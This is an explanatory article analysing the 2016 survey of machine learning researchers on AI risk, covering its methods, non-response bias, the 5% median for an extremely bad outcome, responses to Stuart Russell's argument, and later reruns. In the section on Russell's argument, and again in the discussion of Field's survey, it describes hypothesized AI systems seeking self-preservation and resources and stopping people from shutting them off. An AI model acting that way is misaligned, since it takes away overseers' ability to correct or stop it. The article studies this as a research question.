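# What the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers found on AI risk and safety research

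## Who was surveyed, and how well do they represent the field?

In May and June 2016, several hundred machine learning researchers filled in an online questionnaire about the future of artificial intelligence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines better than people at every task would prove "extremely bad" for humanity (for example, by causing human extinction). Seventy percent agreed that computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument about capable systems pursuing a slightly wrong objective identifies a problem of at least moderate importance. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give research on minimizing AI's risks more priority than it had at the time.

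Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran the survey with Owain Evans of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and two Yale political scientists, Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang. Grace and Salvatier worked at AI Impacts, a group in Berkeley, California, that studies how AI may develop. The paper presents the survey as a way to give policymakers forecasts they need for planning. The team had a narrower reason for asking about risk. Several famous researchers had voiced worry about AI, and AI Impacts' results page, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), notes that outsiders could hardly tell whether they were hearing a "loud minority" or the visible part of a larger group.

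### Earlier polls of experts

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, had run a survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to about 550 people and got 170 replies, a rate of 31%. They asked respondents to suppose that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). The worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", received an average of 18% from all respondents and 8% from the 29 who were on a list of the 100 most cited AI authors.

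The mix of respondents explains much of that gap. Of the 170 replies, 115 came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organized or hosted on the philosophy and theory of AI or on artificial general intelligence, the attempt to build machines with broad rather than specialized ability. These two groups gave averages of 18% and 24%. Members of a Greek association of AI researchers gave 6%, though only about one in ten answered. The overall figure therefore came mostly from people with a prior interest in the subject, and the figure for eminent technical researchers was based on 29 replies.

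The other poll was conducted in March 2016, when the AAAI, a professional society for AI researchers, sent 193 of its fellows a single question on behalf of Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI. It asked when we will achieve superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty fellows replied (41%). None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni used the results in an article published in *MIT Technology Review* on September 20, 2016, which said that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* summarizes the data.

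That question was not about danger, which was Dafoe and Russell's main objection in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that Etzioni had treated anything beyond 25 years as too far off to foresee, and had inferred from late dates that the respondents saw no threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They also pointed out that more than half of the respondents in Müller and Bostrom's most-cited group had given a bad or extremely bad outcome at least a 15% chance. Both men were involved in the 2016 survey, Dafoe as a co-author and Russell because his argument appeared in it, but the objection holds regardless. In his printed response, dated November 2, Etzioni maintained that the article had offered "unique data" on the risk of AI and did not address the objection.

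### How the 2016 survey worked

Grace's team collected its answers from May 3 to June 28, before Etzioni's article came out. The survey population was everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. This criterion left little room for the organizers' own judgment about who counts as an expert, and reliance on such judgment was the weakness of the earlier Oxford poll. The team contacted 1,634 authors, and 352 (21%) responded.

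The invitation revealed little about the survey's subject. Grace recalled a year later that it mentioned "progress in the field" and offered money. The welcome page, preserved in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (ESPAI stands for Expert Survey on Progress in AI), describes a study of progress in artificial intelligence, estimates that it will take 12 minutes, promises confidentiality and doesn't mention danger from AI. The survey had seven parts. The question on good and bad outcomes was in the third, after forecasts of when machines would match people and a part on whether AI that does research might suddenly accelerate progress. The questions on Russell's argument and safety research came near the end. To keep the questionnaire short, the software gave each person a random subset of the questions, so as few as 24 people answered some of the forecasts about particular tasks. Answers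 from such small groups are noisier, but assigning questions at random doesn't bias them in any direction.

Several questions depend on the survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Müller and Bostrom had used the same term for a much weaker machine, one able to do *most* professions as well as a *typical* person, so respondents in the two polls were judging the consequences of different machines.

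The figures are also different kinds of average. Müller and Bostrom reported means for their outcome question, while the 5% from 2016 is a median. A few very high answers can pull a mean upward. If five people say 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 58%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15%. The drop from 18%, or even from 8%, to 5% therefore does not show that researchers changed their opinions.

Answers can also change with a question's wording, even when the two versions are logically equivalent. Grace's team tested the forecasts for this framing effect and found a large one. Respondents asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing gave a median of 40. Others, asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, gave a median of 30%, as AI Impacts reports. The 2016 survey used only one wording for the outcome question, so it can't show whether framing affected the 5% figure.

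The paper appeared as a preprint in 2017 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2018. AI Impacts has since repeated nearly all the questions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report 738 respondents in 2022 (a 17% response rate) and 2,778 in 2023 (15%). For the 2023 survey, the team widened the pool from two publication venues to six. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 it said the results were still forthcoming.

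### Respondents and non-respondents compared

Four in five people did not answer the survey, so non-response bias could distort its results. This bias arises if those who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. Non-respondents' opinions are hard to find out, so in February 2017 the team used public profiles to look up the citation count, career length, gender and undergraduate region of respondents and of a random sample of 399 non-respondents.

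| | Respondents | Non-respondents | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean citations | 2,741 | 4,528 | 0.011 |
| Mean years since starting a PhD | 8.6 | 11.1 | 0.00006 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | 0.020 |
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 0.28 |
| First degree in Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% | 0.28 |
| First degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 0.31 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. Grace and colleagues call the differences small, which is fair for region but understates the differences in the other traits. Non-respondents had about 65% more citations on average, two and a half more years in the field, and nearly twice the share of women, so the sample leaned toward men and toward junior, less cited researchers. The citation gap persists on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of extreme values, so a few highly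 cited researchers do not explain it.

Whether the sample's skew matters depends on how strongly these traits correlate with views about risk. The 2016 paper shows only that citations and seniority did not predict when people expected HLMI. In the 2023 rerun, seniority had little effect on the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes, while women tended to consider both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes less likely. Since women made up about a tenth of the field, doubling their share of the 2016 sample could not have moved a median far. The survey team's more careful claim, that they can rule out a large bias from the traits they measured, seems right.

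The sources give different numbers of respondents. The paper uses 352 for the response rate and 406 for the comparison of traits, while Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, counts 355 answers to the outcome question alone. Neither source explains why the figures differ. If the total were 406, the response rate would be about 25%, which is not a substantive change.

NIPS and ICML authors represent machine learning, which is only part of AI. Grace and colleagues point to a 2017 survey in which the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked other specialists a nearly identical question about HLMI. The median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, compared with 2057 in the 2016 survey. The groups agree closely about timing, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they might still disagree about other things, which would include risk.

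### Did worried researchers answer more often?

A match on age and citations would not rule out bias if people who fear AI are more likely to answer surveys about it. Some skeptics certainly do decline. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's poll and told them that even formulating such a questionnaire was "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then emailed 28 other non-respondents to urge them to reply, received three more responses, and compared only the dates in them.

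The same worry came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, under AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results. One commenter argued that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey, and noted that many medical journals refuse surveys with response rates below 60%. The 2016 survey's rate was also far below that. In 2023, about 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. Another commenter calculated that the true share would be around 20% if worried researchers had been three times as likely to respond, but thought so large a difference implausible. Even the largest demographic differences in response were around one and a half times, and the invitation mentioned only progress in AI.

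Grace answered the charge at length in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, mostly with evidence from 2023. Only 10.3% of respondents that year said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so roughly a tenth at most were committed safety researchers. The stronger evidence is that respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as the whole group. People who have barely discussed the topic are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise an alarm.

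That is a good argument about 2023, and part of it also applies to 2016. In 2016, 8% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts were a small minority then too. Grace adds that AI Impacts was "extremely non-famous" in 2016, so few people could have guessed the theme from the sender's name, but the median for an extremely bad outcome was the same 5% as in the reruns. However, the most persuasive part of the case is the breakdown of risk answers by how much thought people had given the matter, and Grace gives no such breakdown for 2016.

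Another part of the reply does not apply well to the 2016 survey. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so not many skeptics could have quit partway in irritation. For 2016, Grace reported that about three quarters of those who agreed to take the survey reached the outcome question. The two percentages have different bases, because the 2023 figure leaves out 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. Counting them, about 81% of those who opened it finished. In the 2022 rerun, 73% of respondents finished, which is closer to the 2016 figure than to the 2023 one.

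In the worst case, everyone who dropped out would have given a lower chance of disaster than those who stayed. With 5% missing, the true median would then be the answer at about the 47th percentile of those who stayed, which Grace notes was still a 5% chance in 2023. With a quarter missing, as in 2016, it would be the answer at the 33rd percentile, which could well be lower than the reported median. This assumption is extreme, however. Grace says the missing quarter left before reaching the outcome question, so talk of extinction cannot have driven them away, though the earlier questions about machines surpassing people might have.

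A much larger group never started the survey. Grace wrote in 2017 that "we don't know" their views, and the 2025 reply still lists non-response bias among the survey's real limitations. In that reply, Grace suggests paying some invitees far more than the $50 offered in 2023 to see whether the answers change. In the forum discussion, a member of the survey team said that an earlier offer of $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

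## What chance did respondents give to an extremely bad outcome?

The 5% figure comes from a single question. Grace's team told respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and asked how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. The medians below come from Grace and colleagues, and the means come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the results page for the survey's first rerun.

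| Long-run effect of HLMI on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 27% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 14% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 9% |

On average, respondents gave a 57% chance to the two good outcomes and a 23% chance to the two bad ones. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that only 3% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 50% or more.

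### Why the medians and means differ

The medians add up to 80%, although each person's five answers had to total 100%. Each median is the middle answer for a single outcome, so the five medians need not come from the same person. If three people each put 100% on a different outcome, for example, every outcome would have a median of 0%. Averaging preserves the total, so the five means add up to 100%.

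The gap between 5% and 9% has a different cause. High answers raised the mean. Respondents who gave at least even odds account for only part of the gap. They were 3% of the sample and each answered between 50% and 100%, so they contributed 1.5 to 3 percentage points to the mean. Without them, the mean would still have been roughly 6% to 8%, so quite a few others gave answers well above 5%.

The median is useful for describing a typical researcher, while the mean reflects both how many respondents worry and how much they worry. If the most worried tenth of respondents doubled their answers, the mean would rise but the median would stay the same.

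### What a median of 5% means

The median answer among those who answered was a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. This does not mean that 5% of researchers expected disaster, a misreading that AI Impacts has had to correct.

The figure is also conditional on HLMI existing, so a researcher who doubted that such machines would ever exist could still have answered 5%. Someone who thought HLMI had a 60% chance of ever arriving, and a 5% chance of leading to disaster if it did, would put the chance of disaster from HLMI at 3%. The question did not cover harm from weaker AI systems.

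The phrase "in the long run" sets no deadline, so the 5% is not the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 or within anyone's lifetime. The 5% also covers any cause, such as machines that pursue the wrong goals or people who use machines as weapons. Because respondents were judging the overall impact, those who foresaw serious harms but larger benefits would have put that future under "on balance good".

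### How low could the field's average have been?

About a quarter of those who started the survey left before this question, and most of the researchers contacted never started it. The survey team did not publish a lower bound that allows for these missing answers, but a rough one is easy to calculate. Grace counted 355 answers to the question, with a mean of 9%. These came from about three quarters of those who started, so if everyone who dropped out earlier had answered 0%, the mean would be three quarters of 9%, or about 7%. If the rest of the 1,634 researchers contacted had also answered 0%, the mean would be 9% × 355 ÷ 1,634, or about 2%.

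The assumption behind the 2% is very hard to believe. It requires that all 1,279 machine learning researchers who didn't respond saw no chance of an extremely bad outcome, whereas only a quarter of the respondents in 2022 answered 0%. If the nonrespondents would have given, on average, half the probability that respondents gave, the mean would be about 5.5%. Under the extreme assumption, the mean would still be 2%, but the median would drop to 0% because the assumed zeros would far outnumber the real answers.

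### What did respondents have in mind?

"Extremely bad" is vague, and extinction was only an example, so a respondent might have been thinking of a permanent dictatorship. For the 2022 rerun, AI Impacts therefore added two questions that were more direct and gave each to a random subset of respondents. One asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. The other asked about the same outcomes as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median was 10%.

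The median answer was 10% for extinction from loss of control but only 5% for extinction from AI advances overall. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than all the ways together. AI Impacts suggests that the gap could be chance, since different people answered the two questions, or that respondents may have relied on the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a specific story more probable because it fits the picture they already have. The much larger 2023 survey found the same medians, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

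In 2023 AI Impacts took the answers to the direct questions as a sign that much of the "extremely bad" category refers to disasters on the scale of extinction. By 2025 Grace was more cautious, noting in the AI Impacts FAQ that some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about such risks, so shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. The cautious reading suits the 2016 figure better, because the later questions went to different people, did not separate extinction from disempowerment, and dropped the assumption that HLMI will exist. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so two questions can both have a median of 5% even if they measure different beliefs.

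### Did they mean a much smaller number?

According to AI Impacts, Grace remarked when the results first came out that a 5% chance of something close to extinction could turn out to be "misuse of small probabilities". People who rarely state probabilities might write 5% for an event they consider extremely unlikely. An experiment that Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 gives some support to this worry. They showed one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than the other group's.

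Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that a person whose real estimate is one in a million, and who feels obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, which are unlikely to be confused attempts at a tiny number. It would be strange if the true answers included many above 10% but hardly any near 5%. Grace knows of no other study that has found an effect like Karger's. If the effect were common, we would expect people to lower their estimates sharply after thinking harder about the subject. But in 2023, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

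The point about rounding is convincing, but many people may still have no settled number in mind and take a cue from the question's format. In 2016, respondents had to divide 100% among five boxes, which may have tempted them to put something in each. Two results from 2022 suggest that this had little effect on the median. The direct questions, which had no boxes, produced medians at least as high, and a quarter of respondents put zero in the worst box.

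### A question without a mechanism

In *Scientific American*, Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, criticized the 2023 rerun of the survey for asking about human extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. The 2016 question didn't specify how either, and respondents reached it before reading Russell's argument. They had no chain of events to check their estimates against, and two people who both wrote 5% may have imagined unrelated disasters.

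That makes the answers harder to interpret, but it probably did not inflate them. The one version of the extinction question that named a cause, human inability to control AI, received the highest median. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace defends asking the question on the grounds that people have often said nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. That would be reassuring to the public if it were true, and even very uncertain answers are enough to show that it is false. Grace adds that policymakers act on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down. These are good reasons to run the survey, but they do not answer van Erven's complaint about what the numbers refer to.

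### How good are these researchers at forecasting?

The 2016 answers about timing are highly inconsistent. Respondents asked about HLMI gave it a 50% chance within 45 years. Those asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, gave it a 50% chance within 122 years. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so full automation cannot come later than HLMI. AI Impacts points out a thousandfold difference in the median chances for a date 20 years ahead, which were 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation. The gap has exceeded 60 years in all three surveys with published forecasts for both, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. One possible cause is that people asked about full automation had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. If a change of wording can move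 a probability that far, the 5% chance given to an extremely bad outcome is not a precise measurement.

The forecasts made in 2016 also have a mixed record. Grace and colleagues reported an even chance that AI would match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest, in about 34 years, and would routinely prove theorems fit for top journals in about 43. AI systems matched the best Putnam entrants within ten years. By late 2026 they were also proving theorems of that standard, although the 2016 description required machines to come up with the theorems too. Respondents asked for the chance of each milestone within ten years had given a median of 5%, the same as for an extremely bad outcome. Two hand-picked examples can't show how often such 5% forecasts come true, and other dates from 2016 look too early, since later respondents gave later dates for 15 of 18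 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of more recent forecasts and found that AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, though they did better than forecasters with strong records in geopolitics. None of this shows whether 5% was too high or too low, but respondents who expected HLMI around 2061 may have been counting on decades to prepare for it. Grace regards such answers as weak evidence, "rough estimates" that need more careful analysis and whose exact numbers are a poor basis for action.

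### Later answers

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, two members of the 2016 team, also worked on a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that this survey's median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The other four medians, from best outcome to worst, were 20%, 27%, 16% and 10%, close to those of 2016. AI Impacts warns that the 2019 survey reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so the lower figure may not reflect a change of opinion.

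The 2022 rerun repeated the 2016 question exactly, and the median for an extremely bad outcome was again 5%, but the answers were more pessimistic by other measures. The mean for that outcome rose from 9% to 14%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9%. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. It is harder to say whether individual researchers had become more worried, because the two samples consisted largely of different people and the field had grown a great deal in between.

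In 2023 the median was again 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the direct question about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances had a mean of 16.2% across 1,321 answers. The paper's own survey asked nearly the same question of the audience at a public event at Harvard and found a mean of 50.5% before the event began, which suggests how high the figure can be in a group that chose to attend. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of the 2023 researchers thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

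AI Impacts has released the results of the 2024 rerun, which 1,580 researchers answered. The announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes their expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" but gives no median for an extremely bad outcome.

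## Did respondents accept Russell's argument, and did they want more safety research?

Near the end of the 2016 survey, Grace's team showed some respondents a passage in which Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarizes an argument that highly advanced AI could be dangerous. The team then asked three questions about the passage, which gave respondents a specific mechanism to judge, as the outcome question had not. The team also asked how much priority society should give to AI safety research.

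### The argument respondents read

Russell wrote the passage in 2014 as a comment on Edge, a website where scientists discuss one another's ideas. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, had argued there that fear of machines taking over the world resembled a religious belief. Lanier thought the real danger came from devices that can do physical harm, such as cheap assassination drones, and that it made little difference whether terrorists or an algorithm controlled them. Russell replied that many people in the discussion were rebutting weak arguments, such as the idea that machines will spontaneously become conscious and evil, and ignoring stronger ones.

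Russell's own concern was machines that are very good at making decisions. A good decision, in this sense, is one likely to score highly on the machine's utility function, a numerical measure of how desirable each outcome is. The survey's excerpt, which AI Impacts reproduces, then gives two premises:

1. The utility function may not match human values perfectly, because those values are very hard to pin down.
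2. Any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and to acquire physical and computational resources, because both help it to succeed at its task.

In the last step, Russell argues that when a system optimizes an objective that depends on only *k* of the *n* variables it controls, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be "highly undesirable". He compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

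For example, a system might divide 100 units of water a day between a farm and a river, so the farm's share *x* and the river's share *y* add up to 100. Its designers tell it to maximize the harvest, which equals 10√*x*, so each extra unit of water helps a little less than the one before. The objective depends only on *x*, so *n* is 2 and *k* is 1. The harvest is largest when the farm gets all 100 units, which leaves the river dry. The system doesn't have to be hostile to the river to do this, because more water always increases the harvest and the objective gives no value to water left in the river.

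If the designers had also included the river in the objective, for example by maximizing 10√*x* + 5√*y*, the best split would have been 80 units for the farm and 20 for the river. The harvest would have fallen only from 100 to about 89. Under the first objective, then, the river gets nothing in exchange for a modest gain in crops.

Russell's argument needs the word "often" because the system would have no reason to touch the river if the farm and the river had separate water supplies. The outcome also depends on how capable the system is. A weak system that could move only 10 units from an even split would leave the river with 40. By the second premise, a very capable system would also have reason to stop anyone from closing its pumps and to look for water beyond the original 100 units.

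The survey's excerpt from Russell's comment ended with the reference to Midas. It left out the next sentence, in which Russell warned that a highly capable decision maker could have an irreversible impact on humanity. Respondents could therefore agree with the excerpt without endorsing a claim about catastrophe.

### Important, but less valuable to work on

The percentages below come from Grace and colleagues, with the answer options as they appeared in the questionnaire.

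| Question about the problem | Lowest answer | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it important? | Not a real problem: 11% | Not important: 19% | Moderately important: 31% | Very important: 34% | Among the most important in the field: 5% |
| How valuable is it to work on today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much less: 22% | Less: 41% | As valuable: 28% | More: 7% | Much more: 1.4% |
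| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Much easier: 7% | Easier: 19% | As hard: 42% | Harder: 23% | Much harder: 10% |

Seventy percent of respondents called the problem at least moderately important, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Thirty-three percent thought it was harder than those other problems, and 26% thought it was easier.

Almost half of the 70% chose "moderately important", the mildest of the three positive options, while 39% of all respondents chose a stronger one. The paper's table understates these stronger answers because it labels the fourth option "an important problem" instead of the questionnaire's "a very important problem".

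Grace and colleagues do not say how many people answered these three questions, but the number can be roughly estimated from the 1.4%, which could be two people out of 138 to 148. It could also be one out of about 70 or three out of about 215, but 167 people answered the question on safety research, so a number near 140 is more plausible. With a sample of that size, the margin of error on the 70% would be about 8 percentage points.

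Seventy percent of respondents called the problem important, and 63% thought it less valuable to work on. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% gave both answers, because the two figures add up to 133%. That is nearly half of those who called the problem important.

This combination is reasonable. The first four options for the importance question involved no comparison, while the value question asked how work done *today* compared with everything else in AI. A researcher who expected HLMI in the 2060s could consider the problem serious and still think that later researchers, who would know what advanced systems look like, were better placed to solve it. The survey did not ask respondents for their reasons, but the answers to another question hint at one. Seventy-four respondents described the misunderstandings they thought lay behind other people's concerns about AI risk.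 According to AI Impacts, the most common specific answer, which 13 people gave, was that others underestimate how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress.

The survey also left out a later part of Russell's Edge comment, where he argued that researchers would have to solve the problem even for relatively unintelligent systems that operate among people. Respondents therefore judged the value of working on the problem without seeing this practical reason not to wait.

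The three questions did not cover whether Russell's argument is correct. A researcher might reject the premise about self-preservation and still answer that the passage "points at" an important problem, since badly specified objectives also cause trouble in ordinary machine learning. The team did ask whether a different argument was correct, namely that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Only 29% thought that argument likely to be broadly correct, and 50% thought it unlikely.

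The answers support the claim that most respondents did not dismiss the problem Russell described. AI Impacts went further in its summary of the 2016 results, writing that machine learning researchers broadly supported "the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". That goes too far, because the survey did not ask about Russell's premises separately, and half of those asked about the argument for explosive progress doubted it.

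### What did "more safety research" mean?

The survey defined AI safety research as AI-related research aimed mainly at minimizing the potential risks of AI systems and not at improving their capabilities. Any reduction in risk that better capabilities would bring anyway did not count. The definition came with four examples:

- making machine learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety and robustness
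- research on long-term existential risks from AI
- formal verification for AI, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification
- policy research on how to maximize the public benefits of AI

The survey then asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". In the 2016 paper's table, 5% answered much less, 6% less, 41% about the same, 35% more and 12% much more.

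The published totals differ slightly. The table adds up to 47% for more safety research and 11% for less, while the paper's text gives 48% and 12%. When AI Impacts reported the 2022 results, it listed the 2016 answers as 49% for more, 13% for less and 38% for about the same. None of these sources explains the differences, but they are too small to affect any conclusion. Grace and colleagues report 167 answers, so the gap between 47% and 49% is about three people. The margin of error is nearly 8 points either way, so the survey can't show whether a majority of the field wanted more safety research in 2016.

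The definition of safety research is broad enough that someone who wanted more interpretable medical software and thought extinction scenarios absurd could sincerely answer "more". This helps explain how nearly half could want more safety research when only 8% thought Russell's problem more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. The two questions also set different standards, because a problem could be less valuable to work on than most others in AI and still deserve more research if society currently spends almost nothing on it.

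In 2023 the team showed half of the respondents a fifth example, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models, and their answers barely differed from those of the other half. But both groups saw the original four examples, so the test can't show how people would have answered about existential risk alone.

It is also hard to know what level of current spending respondents had in mind. Two researchers could both think safety should receive 5% of the money spent on AI research, but one who believes it now receives 1% would answer "more", while one who believes it already receives 5% would answer "about the same". The survey did not give the current level or ask people to estimate it. It also did not mention a trade-off, such as less money for other research, so "more" was an easy answer to give. The result is best read as showing only the direction of change respondents favored, with about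 four times as many wanting an increase as a cut.

### Later answers

AI Impacts repeated these questions in 2022 and 2023. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports between 1,274 and 1,329 answers to each question, so the 2023 percentages are much more precise than the 2016 ones. The table's 2016 figures on safety research come from the recount.

| Share of respondents | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
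|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is at least moderately important | 70% | 82% | 86% |
| It is among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| It is less valuable to work on today than other problems | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| It is more valuable to work on today | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| It is harder than other problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Safety research should have more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |
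| Safety research should have *much* more priority | 14% | 33% | 34% |
| Safety research should have less priority | 13% | 11% | 8% |

The largest change was in how valuable respondents thought it was to work on Russell's problem. In 2016, those who thought it less valuable than other problems outnumbered those who thought it more valuable by more than seven to one. By 2023 the two groups were about equal. The share who considered the problem unusually hard also rose over this period. If difficulty had been the main reason for leaving the problem alone in 2016, we would expect its perceived value to have fallen as its perceived difficulty rose, but it rose too. Lower expected urgency is a more natural explanation for the 2016 answers, although these totals can't show why any individual answered as they did.

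The share of respondents who wanted more safety research rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022. The share who answered "much more" rose by 19 points, while the share who answered simply "more" stayed at 35%. "About the same" fell by 18 points, and the share who wanted less hardly changed. The 20-point rise is about twice the margin of error for comparing samples this small, so it probably wasn't due to chance.

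Most of this change may have come within about three years of the 2016 survey, with opinion nearly flat since. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports that 68% of the 524 respondents to the 2019 survey wanted AI safety, broadly defined, to have more priority. Some of them had also taken part in 2016, so the comparison is inexact. ChatGPT can't have caused the rise, because the 2022 survey closed in August, before ChatGPT's release in November.

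In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues also asked about concerns other than Russell's problem. Researchers rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage various issues over the next ten years, and they gave almost all of them high ratings. Their top five included bias in criminal justice, the safety of autonomous vehicles and failures of critical AI systems. They considered value alignment, defined in the survey as AI systems being safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, less important than the American public did.

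As with the outcome question, these comparisons can't show whether individual researchers changed their minds. In 2022, AI Impacts also contacted the people who had completed the 2016 and 2019 surveys, so it could compare the same researchers' answers over time. That comparison could separate changes of mind from changes in who works in the field, but the percentages in the table don't come from it. The journal paper on the reruns, published in October 2025, includes answers from 2022 and 2023 but not 2024.

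### How well did researchers know the argument?

Russell's second premise is a version of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested how well AI experts knew this and other concepts from safety research. (P(doom) is a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 replied.

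According to Field's abstract, only 21% of these experts had heard of instrumental convergence. But in the paper's own table, 63% had either never heard of the concept or only heard of it, so at least 37% knew a little or more about it. The 21% appears to be the share who knew it well or fairly well. Even by the table's figures, nearly nine years after the 2016 survey, most of these experts had no real knowledge of an idea central to the case for AI risk.

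The 2016 answers still have some value because the survey stated the premise in plain words. A person doesn't need to know the technical term to see that a machine can't finish its task after someone switches it off. Many of Field's experts were also unfamiliar with specialized terms from ordinary machine learning; 41%, for example, had never heard of Markov random fields or had only heard of them. But if researchers were no more familiar with the safety term in 2016, many respondents were probably judging Russell's argument on a first reading.

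Field also came closer than the 2016 survey to asking whether the second premise is true. About half (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI. This differs slightly from Russell's argument that such behavior would follow from the assigned task rather than appear by itself. 35% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly.

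The experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Field concludes that AI safety communication should start with better explanations of the basic concepts. Concern may also lead to familiarity, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers would strengthen the correlation, since they tend to be both worried and well informed. They made up about 9% of the sample, and Field reached most of them through a Cambridge fellowship program.

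The tension between importance and urgency appears in this survey too. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements.

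## How were the figures cited afterward?

AI Impacts published its interpretation of the results on June 8, 2017, soon after the preprint appeared. In *Some survey results!*, Grace (2017) saw "broad support" among machine learning researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments, but the survey's questions could not establish that much. Part of Grace's evidence was that a third of researchers thought Russell's problem at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. The figure is accurate, but Grace used a minority view as evidence of broad support, since nearly two thirds thought the problem less valuable.

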